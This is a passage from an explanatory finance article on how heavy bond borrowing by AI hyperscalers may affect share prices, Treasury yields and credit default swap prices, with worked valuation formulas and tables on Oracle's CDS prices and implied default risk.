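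A 40-year bond also doesn't guarantee 7% a year over Mittal's ten years, because its owner would have to sell it with 30 years left. If yields had risen to 8% by then, the bond would sell for about $89 per $100 of face value, and the investor would have earned about 6.4% a year. If yields had fallen to 6%, the investor would have earned about 7.7% a year. Both figures assume that the investor reinvests the interest at 7%. Shareholders face a much wider range of returns, which supports Mittal's point about how much has to go wrong. But if AI succeeds, shareholders can earn much more than 7%, while lenders can't. PIMCO also earns its fees mainly by managing bonds, so it benefits if investors prefer them to shares.

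### What a higher required return does to a price

The return investors demand before they will hold a share is its required return. The simplest way to turn it into a price is to assume that a company's payments to shareholders grow at the same rate forever:

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{D(1+g)^{t-1}}{(1+r)^t} = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Here *P* is the share price, *D* next year's payment, *r* the required return and *g* the growth rate, which must be lower than *r*. At a required return of 8%, a share that will pay $1 next year, with growth of 5%, is worth $1 divided by 0.03, or $33.33. If the required return rises to 8.5% and the company's business doesn't change, the share is worth $1 divided by 0.035, or $28.57, which is 14% less.

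The loss depends heavily on growth:

| Growth of payments | Price at a required return of 8% | Price at 8.5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16.67 | $15.38 | −8% |
| 5% | $33.33 | $28.57 | −14% |
| 6% | $50.00 | $40.00 | −20% |

A half-point rise in yields lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 4%. Shares lose more because most of their value comes from payments decades away, and a higher required return reduces the present value of distant payments the most.

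The hyperscalers are an extreme case now because they are spending cash that shareholders might otherwise get. If the payments in the 5% example start five years later, the same half-point rise cuts the price by 16% instead of 14%. A delay also lowers the price more when required returns are high. Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, told Patterson and Mallaby that if companies adopt AI slowly, many assets will prove overpriced simply because the cash arrives too late.

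The formula's result also depends on which bonds Mittal meant. With growth of 5%, raising the required return from 8.7%, based on an average hyperscaler bond, to 10%, based on one of the highest-yielding ones, would cut the share price by 26%.

But a higher bond yield doesn't have to raise the required return by the same amount. The required return is the yield on a safe bond plus the equity risk premium, the extra return investors want for owning shares. If investors become more confident, the premium shrinks and share prices don't have to fall. PIMCO's June outlook put the US premium near the low end of its range since the Second World War, though the firm did not predict an imminent fall in shares. A low premium could mean that investors see less risk in shares than they used to, or that share prices have yet to adjust to higher yields.

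### What inflation does to the comparison

Investors often compare a bond's yield with a share's earnings yield, which is profit per share divided by price. A share that costs 25 times its yearly profit has an earnings yield of 4%, which looks unattractive next to a bond yielding 7%. The economist Ed Yardeni named this comparison the Fed model in 1997, after a chart in a Federal Reserve report.

Clifford Asness, a founder of the fund manager AQR, argued against comparing shares' earnings yields with bond yields in *Fight the Fed Model* (2003). A bond pays a fixed number of dollars in interest, and inflation reduces what those dollars buy. Companies can usually raise their prices with inflation, so their profits tend to keep up. A bond yield is therefore a nominal return, which includes compensation for inflation, while an earnings yield is closer to a real return, which excludes it. Comparing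 the two makes shares look too expensive when inflation is high and too cheap when it is low.

In the formula, inflation *π* appears in both the required return and growth, and cancels out:

$$r - g = (\rho + \pi) - (\gamma + \pi) = \rho - \gamma$$

Here *ρ* is the real required return and *γ* is real growth. If expected inflation rises by half a point, the required return goes from 8% to 8.5%, growth goes from 5% to 5.5%, and the share is still worth $33.33. So the 14% loss in the earlier example occurs only if yields rise for a reason that doesn't also raise profits.

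This objection mostly doesn't affect Mittal's argument, which compares two nominal returns. If inflation is 3%, the 7% bond earns about 4% in real terms and the 10% share about 7%. The objection does weaken the claim that shares will struggle to return 7%, because at that inflation rate they need a real return of only about 4% a year to match the bond.

Asness tested the Fed model, which compares the earnings yield on shares with bond yields, on many decades of US data. The gap between the two yields was a poor guide to how shares performed over the following ten years, and the earnings yield alone was a better one. But Asness also found that investors tend to pay less for each dollar of profit when bond yields are high. Shares can therefore fall when inflation pushes bond yields up, even if investors sell for mistaken reasons, though shareholders who wait should eventually recover that loss.

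A rise in real yields hurts shares more than a rise caused by inflation, because higher prices for the company's products don't offset it. Some evidence suggests that AI affects real rates in particular. A Lloyds Bank analysis reported by Pound Sterling Live found that, over periods of 20 days or more, changes in the extra yield on hyperscalers' long-term debt probably came before changes in the real interest rate that markets expect for the five years starting five years from now. This is consistent with AI borrowing raising rates, but traders in the two markets could also be reacting to the same news at different speeds.

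### How AI borrowing could raise Treasury yields

A wider spread on Meta's bonds matters mainly to people deciding whether to own Meta, but Treasury yields matter to every shareholder because investors use them as the safe return when working out what return they require on other investments. If AI borrowing raises Treasury yields, it can lower the value of companies that have nothing to do with AI, such as a supermarket chain.

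Suppose an insurer has $100 million of Treasuries coming due and would normally buy more. Amazon is selling a 40-year bond that pays 1.25 percentage points more than Treasuries, so the insurer buys that instead. The government still has a deficit to cover and must offer a slightly higher yield to attract another buyer. Mortgage lenders and other companies price their debt by adding a spread to Treasury yields, so their rates rise as well. Investors then want a higher return from shares, and share prices fall.

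Economists call this crowding out. The term usually describes government borrowing that leaves less money for business, so Ma (2026) adds "reverse" in *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out'*.

In January, when Wall Street estimates of investment-grade bond sales in 2026 went as high as $2.25 trillion, Slok asked what investors would sell or stop buying to make room for the new bonds, GlobeSt (2026) reports. If they cut back on Treasuries, interest rates in general would rise. If they cut back on mortgage bonds, mortgage spreads would widen and homebuyers would pay more, according to *As U.S. debt soars past $38 trillion, the flood of corporate bonds*.

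Yardeni argued in August that the money had come out of Treasuries. So many corporate bonds would normally widen spreads, but spreads had barely moved, and Treasury yields had risen instead. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* supports this view, reporting that private investors abroad bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds over twelve months and a net $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds.

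Yardeni's description is accurate for the corporate bond market as a whole but not for the hyperscalers. Their spreads more than doubled in the year to August, which accounted for most of the rise in their bonds' yields. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that AI bonds compete less directly with Treasuries as their spreads widen. Investors will readily swap a Treasury for an Alphabet bond when the two are nearly alike, but AI bonds become a poorer substitute as their spreads approach those of ordinary companies. MSCI accepts that a large enough supply of bonds can still raise all yields.

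### Spending can raise rates without any bonds

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, makes a broader argument that hardly depends on bonds. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) starts from an economy near full employment, where households and companies are already using the available savings. If data centers need more of those savings, interest rates have to rise until someone else invests less. This wouldn't happen in a deep slump, because data centers could use idle workers and idle savings.

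On this view, the investment itself causes the harm, however companies pay for it. A hyperscaler that builds with its own cash also takes savings out of the market, because it might otherwise have bought Treasuries or returned the money to shareholders who would have invested it elsewhere. The five companies went from a cash surplus to a deficit within a year, which reduced the funds they supply to the rest of the economy by about $157 billion, before counting dividends and buybacks. Selling new shares instead of bonds would not undo this reduction.

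Krugman's evidence is that investment in computers and software has grown as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other investment has shrunk. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, largely because foreign money paid for much of the boom. Krugman sees no comparable inflow in the official data today. The $390 billion that foreign investors spent on corporate bonds doesn't contradict this, because they may have bought fewer Treasuries as a result. The comparison since 2023 is less convincing about what caused the decline in other investment, because offices had lost tenants to remote work and the Fed had already raised rates sharply before the hyperscalers began to borrow much.

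AI companies' indifference to interest rates makes the problem worse for everyone else. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described much of the corporate borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic". Krugman attributes this to how quickly chips lose value, which makes interest a small part of their cost. If a chip loses 20% of its value a year, raising the interest rate from 5.7% to 6.7% increases its yearly cost from 25.7% of the purchase price to 26.7%, a rise of 4%. For a building that loses 2.5% a year, the yearly cost goes from 8.2% to 9.2%, a rise of 12%. If AI companies don't cut back when rates rise, rates must rise further until homebuilders and manufacturers do.

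The average 30-year mortgage rate had reached 7.5% by October 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. A year earlier, the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in "very rough terms" that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth as the boom did (Fortune, 2025). That growth would have come from other sectors, so the boom may have hurt their shareholders by raising interest rates and electricity prices.

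### How large AI borrowing is next to the Treasury's

Michael Cembalest, who chairs market and investment strategy at JPMorgan, produced the figure that made crowding out sound most serious. Tiarsmith (2026), in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, reports that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt by early September, including debt of separate companies whose data center leases the six ultimately support. Cembalest converted the long-term part into $303 billion of "10-year equivalents", equal to about 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing in 2026.

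A 10-year equivalent weights each bond by how much its price moves when yields change:

$$\text{10-year equivalent} = A \times \frac{D_{\text{bond}}}{D_{10}}$$

*A* is the amount of the bond, and the two *D*s are the modified durations of that bond and of a ten-year Treasury. Amazon's new 40-year bond has a duration of about 14.6, compared with about 7.9 for the Treasury. The $2.25 billion Amazon sold therefore counts as $4.2 billion, while its $3.5 billion of three-year bonds counts as only $1.2 billion. Investors in long bonds take on more interest-rate risk, and they want a higher yield for each extra unit of it.

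Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the same unit and got a much smaller share. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls estimated in February that AI companies' investment-grade bonds could add up to $360 billion of 10-year equivalents in 2026, about an eighth of what the Treasury would supply.

The estimates of AI debt are similar, so the difference must come from the measures of Treasury borrowing they are compared with. Cembalest's percentage implies about $446 billion of Treasury borrowing, and the Dallas fraction implies about $2.9 trillion. Cembalest's number covers only part of the year, but that explains little of the gap. Most likely, Cembalest counted long-term Treasury debt after subtracting repayments, while the Dallas economists counted all the debt the Treasury sells, including bonds that replace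 old ones.

| AI debt compared with | Size of the comparison | AI debt as a share |
|---|---|---|
| New long-term Treasury borrowing, January to early September 2026 | About $446 billion | 68% |
| All Treasury issuance in 2026, in 10-year equivalents | About $2.9 trillion | 12% |
| All marketable Treasury debt outstanding | Almost $32 trillion | About 1% |

There is a good argument for Cembalest's choice. When the Treasury replaces a maturing bond, the lender gets cash back and can use it to buy the new one. Tiarsmith notes that the hyperscalers have few bonds coming due, so nearly all the bonds they sell need new money. But investors decide how much long-term debt to hold in total, and AI bonds add very little to the total. The 68% fairly measures how fast AI companies have grown as competitors for new money, but not how much of the rise in yields they caused.

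De Vere and colleagues also describe two ways AI can add long-term debt that a count of bonds would miss. The first involves swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed interest rate and receives a floating one that changes with the market. Private lenders usually charge floating rates, but data center owners want predictable costs, so they take the floating-rate loan and agree to pay a fixed rate on a swap. The other party to the swap then collects a fixed rate for years, much as if it had bought a long bond. People in the market suggested that such deals may have added $50 billion or more of 10-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025.

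Hyperscalers' bonds can also add long-term risk to the market by displacing bank bonds. Banks and other financial companies sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025, and they typically use swaps to turn their fixed payments into floating ones, so their bonds add little long-term risk to the market as a whole. If investors buy a hyperscaler's bond instead of a bank's, the total amount of corporate debt stays the same but the amount of long-term risk goes up.

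The economists then looked for signs of this in prices. Heavy sales of Treasuries should raise Treasury yields relative to swap rates, while heavy use of swaps by data centers should raise swap rates relative to Treasury yields. Either would push 30-year yields up relative to ten-year ones. The economists examined how both gaps respond to the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending for many years instead of renewing short loans. The gap between 30- and ten-year Treasury yields had become more sensitive to the premium on all three measures they tried. The gap between 30-year Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive on two and slightly more sensitive on the third. AI financing should produce roughly this pattern, but the results don't show how much it raised yields.

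### What the $10.3 trillion study estimates

The largest published estimate of AI's demand for capital is that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. It comes from the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose paper the Brookings Institution presented in September 2026. By his figures, railroad investment averaged about 2.4% of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890.

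The method is to price one data center campus and scale up the cost. A campus that draws 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power connections. That is $41 billion per gigawatt. The paper projects that companies will finish 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at that price. The other $2.8 trillion or so must be early spending on another 118 gigawatts that they will finish after 2032.

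An earlier draft from March had a total of $8.2 trillion, based on up to 200 gigawatts of announced and planned projects. The cost per gigawatt was the same, so the increase comes from different assumptions about how much companies will build and when they will spend the money. Those assumptions are the weakest part of the estimate. According to the March draft, supply constraints, such as a shortage of advanced chips, could prevent some of the expansion.

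News coverage often mentions the $10.3 trillion alongside rising borrowing costs, but the study's March draft doesn't estimate the effect on interest rates, and the September abstract doesn't list such an estimate among its results. Brown (2026) reports in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that the economist Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters about the reverse effect, saying companies are too eager to build for recent rate rises to deter them much. Brown also reports the paper's estimate that the infrastructure would need $3.7 trillion of revenue a year within six years to earn a 10% return, the same return Mittal wants from shares.

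*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates the effect on rates. It uses companies' spending to infer what they must believe about AI. Five firms' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI has a small chance of causing a sudden productivity boom. They find that, to justify the spending, one boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

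With those beliefs, the economy would grow by about 7% a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty around that figure. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the interest rate on safe assets would rise by about half a percentage point and the equity risk premium by about three points. The safe rate rises because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more, not because there is a glut of bonds. The uncertainty also makes safe assets more attractive, which helps explain why the safe rate rises so little.

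Together the two increases would raise the required return on shares by 3.5 percentage points. If growth stayed at 5% in the earlier example, a rise from 8% to 11.5% would cut the share price by more than half. But in this model the required return rises because AI may make the economy grow much faster, so growth rises too and the price need not fall. The model also depends on companies' spending being a good guide to future growth. If they are overbuilding, it isn't, and shareholders could face the higher required return with no extra profit.

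### Other reasons Treasury yields rose

In August 2026 the yield on the 30-year Treasury bond reached 5.31%, the highest since 2007. Patterson and Mallaby, who host the podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations, agree that AI debt contributed slightly to the rise. Mallaby thinks the main cause was the federal deficit of almost $2 trillion a year, which requires the government to sell more bonds and adds spending to an economy that already has low unemployment. Inflation was still above the Fed's 2% target, so investors expected the Fed to raise rates.

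Buyers had also become less confident in policy. Mallaby cites tariffs and the sparse public communication of Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, as reasons for investors to want more yield. Ma adds the oil price, which rose because of the war with Iran. TwentyFour Asset Management points to Japanese investors, for years among the steadiest buyers of long-term Treasuries, who can now get attractive yields at home. The firm describes hyperscaler bonds as a marginal addition to these pressures.

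Yields also rose in most of the other G7 countries, Axios reports. The hyperscalers' borrowing could have contributed to that rise, because investors move money between countries and the hyperscalers sell bonds in several currencies. Tony Rodriguez, who heads fixed income strategy at the fund manager Nuveen, thinks that greater demand for capital is raising rates around the world. Still, those countries' own deficits and inflation are simpler explanations for most of the rise.

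On June 5, a report that US employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, more than double the forecast, pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 4.5% and the 30-year yield above 5%. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 4.18% that day. Higher yields appear to have hurt shares, and good economic news was enough to raise yields without an AI bond sale. But the chipmaker Broadcom had also declined to raise its forecast for AI chips, and vedanjanam concludes in *Financed Like Utilities* that nobody can know how much each piece of news mattered.

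Bessent took AI borrowing seriously enough to suggest that the companies sell medium-term bonds instead of long ones. Investors would then take on less long-term risk, even if the companies borrowed just as much. The Treasury also announced that it would buy back some of its own long-term bonds. Long yields fell a little afterward, though a drop in oil prices may have helped. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, once Bessent's mentor, objected that the government should deal with its deficits instead.

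Krugman considers AI the main cause of high long-term rates. People closer to the bond market mostly think it plays a smaller role. BNY found softer demand for long Treasuries as hyperscalers sold record amounts of debt, but called the possible effect modest. PIMCO, whose own Mittal warned about shares, argued around the end of May that AI's financing needs don't override the usual drivers of yields, such as growth and inflation. MSCI expects the effect to be limited in future, partly because wider spreads should discourage borrowing. That reason is doubtful because hyperscalers have reacted little to spreads so far.

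Between August 2025 and the end of October 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.6 points, from 4.3% to 4.9%. If new bonds caused the whole rise, and AI bonds and Treasuries each contributed in proportion to their size, AI's part would be a ninth, or 0.07 points, using the Dallas fraction, and 40%, or 0.24 points, using Cembalest's percentage. In the example with 5% growth and an 8% required return, those increases would lower share prices by about 2% and 7.5%. These are rough estimates of the effect of higher yields, and both are probably too high, because inflation and doubts about the Fed must explain some of the rise, and profits grow along with inflation.

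Even the lower figure, 2%, would be a larger loss than the interest on the bonds. US shares are worth tens of trillions of dollars, so 2% of their value is well over $500 billion, while interest on the whole $309 billion of bonds is about $17.6 billion a year. Most of the loss would fall on shareholders of companies other than the hyperscalers, which make up about 20% of the S&P 500 by value. Hyperscaler shareholders can at least hope that the data centers behind the higher yields will also raise their companies' profits. Owners of a homebuilder or a factory that uses a lot of electricity pay the higher rates either way, and gain only if AI eventually makes their own businesses more productive.

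## Credit default swaps as a warning sign for shares

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults. Unlike a bond's yield, its price depends mostly on the borrower and hardly on general interest rates. In August 2026 Manish Kabra, a strategist at the French bank Société Générale, advised investors to judge the hyperscalers by their CDS prices instead of their earnings per share. These prices give shareholders an early warning only if they reflect news that share prices don't yet reflect.

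### How a CDS works

The buyer of a CDS pays the seller a yearly fee, usually for five years. If the borrower goes bankrupt or misses a payment, the fees stop and the seller covers the loss on its bonds. Traders quote the fee as a percentage of the insured debt. In July 2026 it cost about $212,000 a year to insure $10 million of Oracle's bonds, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026), so the price was 2.12%. If Oracle had then defaulted and its bonds had turned out to be worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would have owed $6 million. (Buyers of standard US contracts on investment-grade companies actually pay a fixed 1% a year and settle the rest in advance, which in this case would have been about $440,000.)

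The buyer doesn't have to own any bonds, and can profit without a default. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle's debt in August 2025 paid 0.43%, or $43,000 a year. A year later, new buyers paid $213,000 a year. The earlier buyer could have sold the contract for a gain of roughly $550,000, although Oracle had made every payment it owed.

Dow Jones reports that the price for Alphabet rose from 0.33% to 0.56% over the same year. The prices for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all reached records in mid-October, though they were far lower than Oracle's, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. Oracle's price has kept climbing, to 3.56% in late November (东方财富网, *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位*, 2026) and 3.85% on December 4 (BriefTea, *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*). Three of the earlier prices below come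 from Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), Cooper at Reuters, and 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*.

| Date | Price of five-year CDS on Oracle | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0.43% | — |
| November 2025 | 0.80% | Unease about technology companies' borrowing |
| December 11, 2025 | 1.39% | Oracle's results missed forecasts |
| Mid-July 2026 | 1.98% | S&P had cut Oracle's rating; a Chinese lab released the AI model Kimi K3 |
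| August 19, 2026 | 2.13% | — |
| October 14, 2026 | 2.88% | Doubts about data center profits |
| November 25, 2026 | 3.56% | — |
| December 4, 2026 | 3.85% | OpenAI's revenue fell short of its target |

Oracle had already passed its previous record, set in December 2008 during the global financial crisis, in March 2026.

### Who buys the protection

Banks use CDS to reduce the risk on loans they have already made. Treasury & Risk's *Boom in Oracle CDS Market Shows Investors Want Hedge Against AI Crash* (2025) describes a group of about 20 banks lending roughly $18 billion for a data center campus in New Mexico that Oracle will rent. If Oracle failed, the campus would lose its tenant and the banks might not get their money back, but a CDS on Oracle would then pay out.

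Investors and hedge funds bought protection too, because they feared Oracle's debts would push its rating into junk. In the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, traders exchanged about $9.2 billion of CDS on Oracle, 22 times as much as a year earlier, according to a Barclays analysis in Treasury & Risk (2025). Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said that month the company was committed to staying investment grade.

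Some buyers of Oracle CDS are less interested in Oracle than in AI as a whole. GMT8 Press reports that John Lloyd of Janus Henderson called the Oracle CDS a key indicator of AI risk in the credit market, and thought its rise reflected the amount of borrowing that AI requires more than a poor opinion of Oracle. Buyers had few alternatives, because CDS on Meta and Alphabet barely traded before the autumn of 2025 (Syz Group, 2026). An investor with a large holding of AI shares could buy Oracle CDS as insurance against a slump, and enough such buyers would raise the price even if nothing had changed at the company.

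Commerzbank's analysts pointed out in FXStreet's *Equities hyperscaler stress and chip volatility* (2026) that in July, CDS on four of the five hyperscalers cost more than the index for investment-grade companies, even though most of the five have much better ratings than the typical company in the index. Demand for hedging probably explains this too. S&P Global (2026) likewise lists trading conditions in the CDS market among the causes of higher prices, along with worries that AI companies invest in and buy from one another.

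Comparing CDS prices with bond prices shows how precise the CDS prices are. If a company's bonds pay 2 percentage points more than Treasuries and a CDS on it costs 1.5% a year, an investor can buy both and keep half a point a year with little default risk. Morgan Stanley recommended buying both for Oracle in October 2025. If trading were easy and cost nothing, investors would quickly close such gaps. But S&P Global's *Not All Investment-Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found that the CDS on Oracle had cost from 0.50 points less than its bond spread to 0.18 points more. For Meta, the CDS cost up to 0.37 points less. A CDS price may therefore move by a few tenths of a point without any change in default risk.

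### What the prices imply about default

As with a bond's spread, the price of a CDS implies a default rate at which the seller would just break even:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{s}{1-R}, \qquad \text{default risk over five years} = 1-e^{-5\lambda}$$

Here *s* is the CDS price, *R* the recovery rate (the part of the debt that lenders get back) and *λ* the yearly default rate. Traders conventionally assume a recovery rate of 40%. For Oracle in August 2026, *λ* was 2.13% divided by 0.6, or 3.55% a year.

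| Company and date | CDS price | Implied default rate per year | Implied default risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, August 2025 | 0.33% | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | 0.56% | 0.93% | 4.6% |
| Oracle, August 2025 | 0.43% | 0.72% | 3.5% |
| Oracle, August 2026 | 2.13% | 3.55% | 16% |
| Oracle, December 4, 2026 | 3.85% | 6.4% | 27% |

CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power, has a much higher implied risk of default. *The Economist* put it above 60% within five years, in an October article quoted by Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). By the same formula, that corresponds to a CDS price of about 11%.

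The default risk implied by the December price depends heavily on how much Oracle's lenders could expect to recover. It would be 21% if they expected to get back only 20% of their money, and 38% if they expected 60%. The recovery rate is hard to estimate because nobody knows what a failed cloud company's half-used chips would sell for.

Historical default rates are much lower than these prices imply. In S&P's default studies, which go back to 1981, just under 1% of investment-grade companies defaulted within five years. The rate was about 0.3% for companies rated AA and between 2% and 3% for those rated BBB-, like Oracle. Alphabet's implied risk in August was therefore about 15 times the historical rate for AA companies, and Oracle's was about six times the rate for BBB- companies. Dow Jones reports an even lower rate, with less than 1% of the investment-grade market defaulting in 26 years.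 That figure may include only companies that were still rated investment-grade when they defaulted, and most are downgraded to junk first.

Sellers of protection want more than to break even, which is the main reason for the difference. They charge extra because companies tend to default in recessions and crashes, when the sellers are losing money elsewhere too, and because a thin market is hard to trade in. *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities, and Risk Premiums* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2005) compared the default rates implied by US corporate bond prices with actual ones. The implied rate was about 13 times the actual rate for AA companies, five times for BBB and twice for BB.

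Dividing by those ratios gives a rough estimate of what investors might actually expect. Alphabet's 4.6% falls to about 0.4%, which is close to the historical record. Oracle's 27% falls to about 6% if investors see it as a BBB company, or about 15% if they see it as BB. The ratios are averages from an earlier period, and hedging demand could make today's larger. Even so, the prices suggest that investors have real concern about default at Oracle and hardly any at Alphabet.

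### Kabra's correlations

Dow Jones reports that Kabra's note, "Watch CDS, Not EPS, for Hyperscalers", compared changes in five-year CDS prices with changes in the hyperscalers' forward price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by the profit per share analysts expect over the coming year). The correlation was −0.29 over about five years, and −0.49 from October 2025, when Oracle's CDS price first jumped. A correlation of −1 would mean the two always moved in opposite directions and in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

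Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. CDS prices therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in valuations over the five years and 24% since October 2025, which leaves about three quarters of the recent variation unrelated to CDS prices.

Kabra's explanation is that investors have become "myopically focused" on the hyperscalers' free cash flow and need for funding. This is plausible. Five years ago, these companies hardly needed lenders, so shareholders could learn little from the cost of insuring their debt. Earnings are also a poor guide to the boom now because most of the new equipment has yet to depreciate.

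But the correlation could have strengthened without any change in what investors care about. Suppose that a one-point rise in CDS prices always goes with the same average fall in valuations, and that everything else affecting valuations varies as much as before. If CDS prices then swing about 1.9 times as much, the correlation goes from −0.29 to −0.49. Forbes and Rigobon (2002) demonstrated this distortion for national stock markets in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*. Kabra selected months with large swings by starting the shorter period when Oracle's CDS price jumped. On December 11, 2025 alone, the price moved by 0.12 points, more than a quarter of its level four months earlier.

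The longer period has a different problem, which is the quality of its older prices. Most of the largest US companies had no traded CDS until late 2025, according to the research firm Bespoke, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026). Many of the older prices, perhaps including the 0.33% for Alphabet, must therefore be dealers' estimates or come from a handful of trades. Stale or inaccurate prices push a correlation toward zero, so the correlation may appear to have strengthened partly because the data improved.

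The shorter period may also contain too few observations to show a change. Dow Jones doesn't specify how often Kabra measured the prices. Weekly changes would give about 46 observations and a margin of error from −0.68 to −0.23, which includes the five-year figure. Daily changes would narrow that range to −0.58 to −0.38, and the strengthening would be harder to attribute to chance.

A falling price-earnings ratio doesn't necessarily mean a loss for shareholders. If a share rises from $100 to $105 while expected profit per share rises from $5 to $6, the ratio falls from 20 to 17.5. With profits growing as fast as they did in 2026, this could easily happen in a week when CDS prices rose.

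### Why bad news moves both prices

In *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974), the economist Robert Merton treated a company's shares and its debt as two claims on the same assets. Suppose the company owes a sum *F* in *T* years, when its assets will be worth *V<sub>T</sub>*. Since lenders are paid first, the two sides then receive:

$$\text{shareholders get } \max(V_T-F,\,0), \qquad \text{lenders get } \min(V_T,\,F)$$

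The shareholders' payoff is the same as that of a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price. Merton could therefore value the shares with the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published for options a year earlier:

$$E = V N(d_1) - F e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(V/F) + (r+\sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

*E* is the value of the shares, *V* the value of the assets today, *r* the safe interest rate, *σ* the volatility of the assets (how much their value tends to vary in a year) and *N* the cumulative normal distribution. The debt is worth *V* minus *E*. Its price determines the spread lenders require, and that spread should be close to the price of a CDS.

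The table shows how a hypothetical company's shares and spread respond to two kinds of news. The company has $100 of assets and owes $60 in five years. The safe rate is 5% and volatility is 30%.

| | Value of the shares | Spread on the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $56.10 | 1.25% |
| Assets lose 10% of their value | $46.93 (−16%) | 1.63% |
| Volatility rises from 30% to 40% | $59.60 (+6%) | 2.91% |

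When the assets lose value, the shares fall and the spread widens together, without either change causing the other. This happened to Oracle on December 4, 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to 信報's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*. OpenAI has agreed to buy more than $300 billion of computing from Oracle. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle's data centers are worth less to both lenders and shareholders. Oracle's CDS price rose by 0.21 points and its shares fell 7.8%.

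A rise in volatility has the opposite effect on the shares, because any extra gains go to shareholders while lenders bear part of any extra losses. So if an AI project makes a company's future more uncertain without lowering its average value, both its CDS price and its share price should rise. But shareholders may also demand a higher return for the added risk, which would reduce or cancel the gain. A rising CDS price is bad news for shareholders when it reflects weaker prospects, but investors can't tell from the price alone whether it does.

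For a company with little debt, Merton's model predicts almost no connection between the share price and the CDS spread. If the same company owed only $15, a 10% fall in its assets would lower its shares by 11% but raise its spread by 0.005 points. The price of a CDS on Alphabet rose by 0.23 points in a year. The model underestimates spreads for safe companies, partly because it doesn't allow for sudden collapses, but Alphabet's rise is so much larger than the model's figure that hedging demand and sellers' caution probably explain most of it.

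The model also doesn't fully describe companies with more debt. In *The Determinants of Credit Spread Changes*, Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Martin (2001) used monthly data for US corporate bonds to test the factors that should matter under the model, including share returns and volatility. They found that these factors together explained only about a quarter of the changes in spreads. Most of the rest came from a common influence on all the bonds, which they suspected was supply and demand in the bond market. Kabra's 24% is almost the same, although the methods differ. The recent link between the hyperscalers' CDS prices and valuations may simply be normal for companies that depend on lenders.

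CDS prices can also affect shares directly, because lenders look at them when deciding how much interest to charge. The extra interest is too small to matter much to shareholders of Amazon or Alphabet. It matters more for Oracle, whose bonds due in 2036 yielded 8.91% on December 4, and a company like CoreWeave might be unable to borrow at all.

### Which market moves first

24/7 Wall St. says credit traders tend to react to risk before share prices fully reflect it. Viral Acharya and Timothy Johnson found some support for this in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives* (2007), a study of 79 North American companies from 2001 to 2004. They first estimated the part of each day's change in a company's CDS price that its share returns could explain. They treated the rest as news that had reached only the CDS market, and tested whether it predicted share returns over the following days.

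Acharya and Johnson found that credit default swap prices moved before share prices only when the news was bad, and only for companies that went on to have credit problems or looked likely to. The effect was stronger for companies that borrowed from more banks. They concluded that some banks were probably trading on what they had learned privately as lenders. An investor couldn't have traded directly on this pattern, because it was clear only later which companies would get into trouble.

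Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson (2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* They studied several hundred US companies from 2001 to 2007 and converted changes in CDS prices into the profit or loss from owning protection, so that they could compare them with share returns. Share returns predicted CDS returns over the following days and weeks, but not the other way round.

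They offer two explanations. Trading CDS is expensive, so anyone with valuable information does better to trade shares. CDS investors also seem to pay less attention. They caught up faster after earnings announcements, which are widely watched, than after equally large share price moves on other days.

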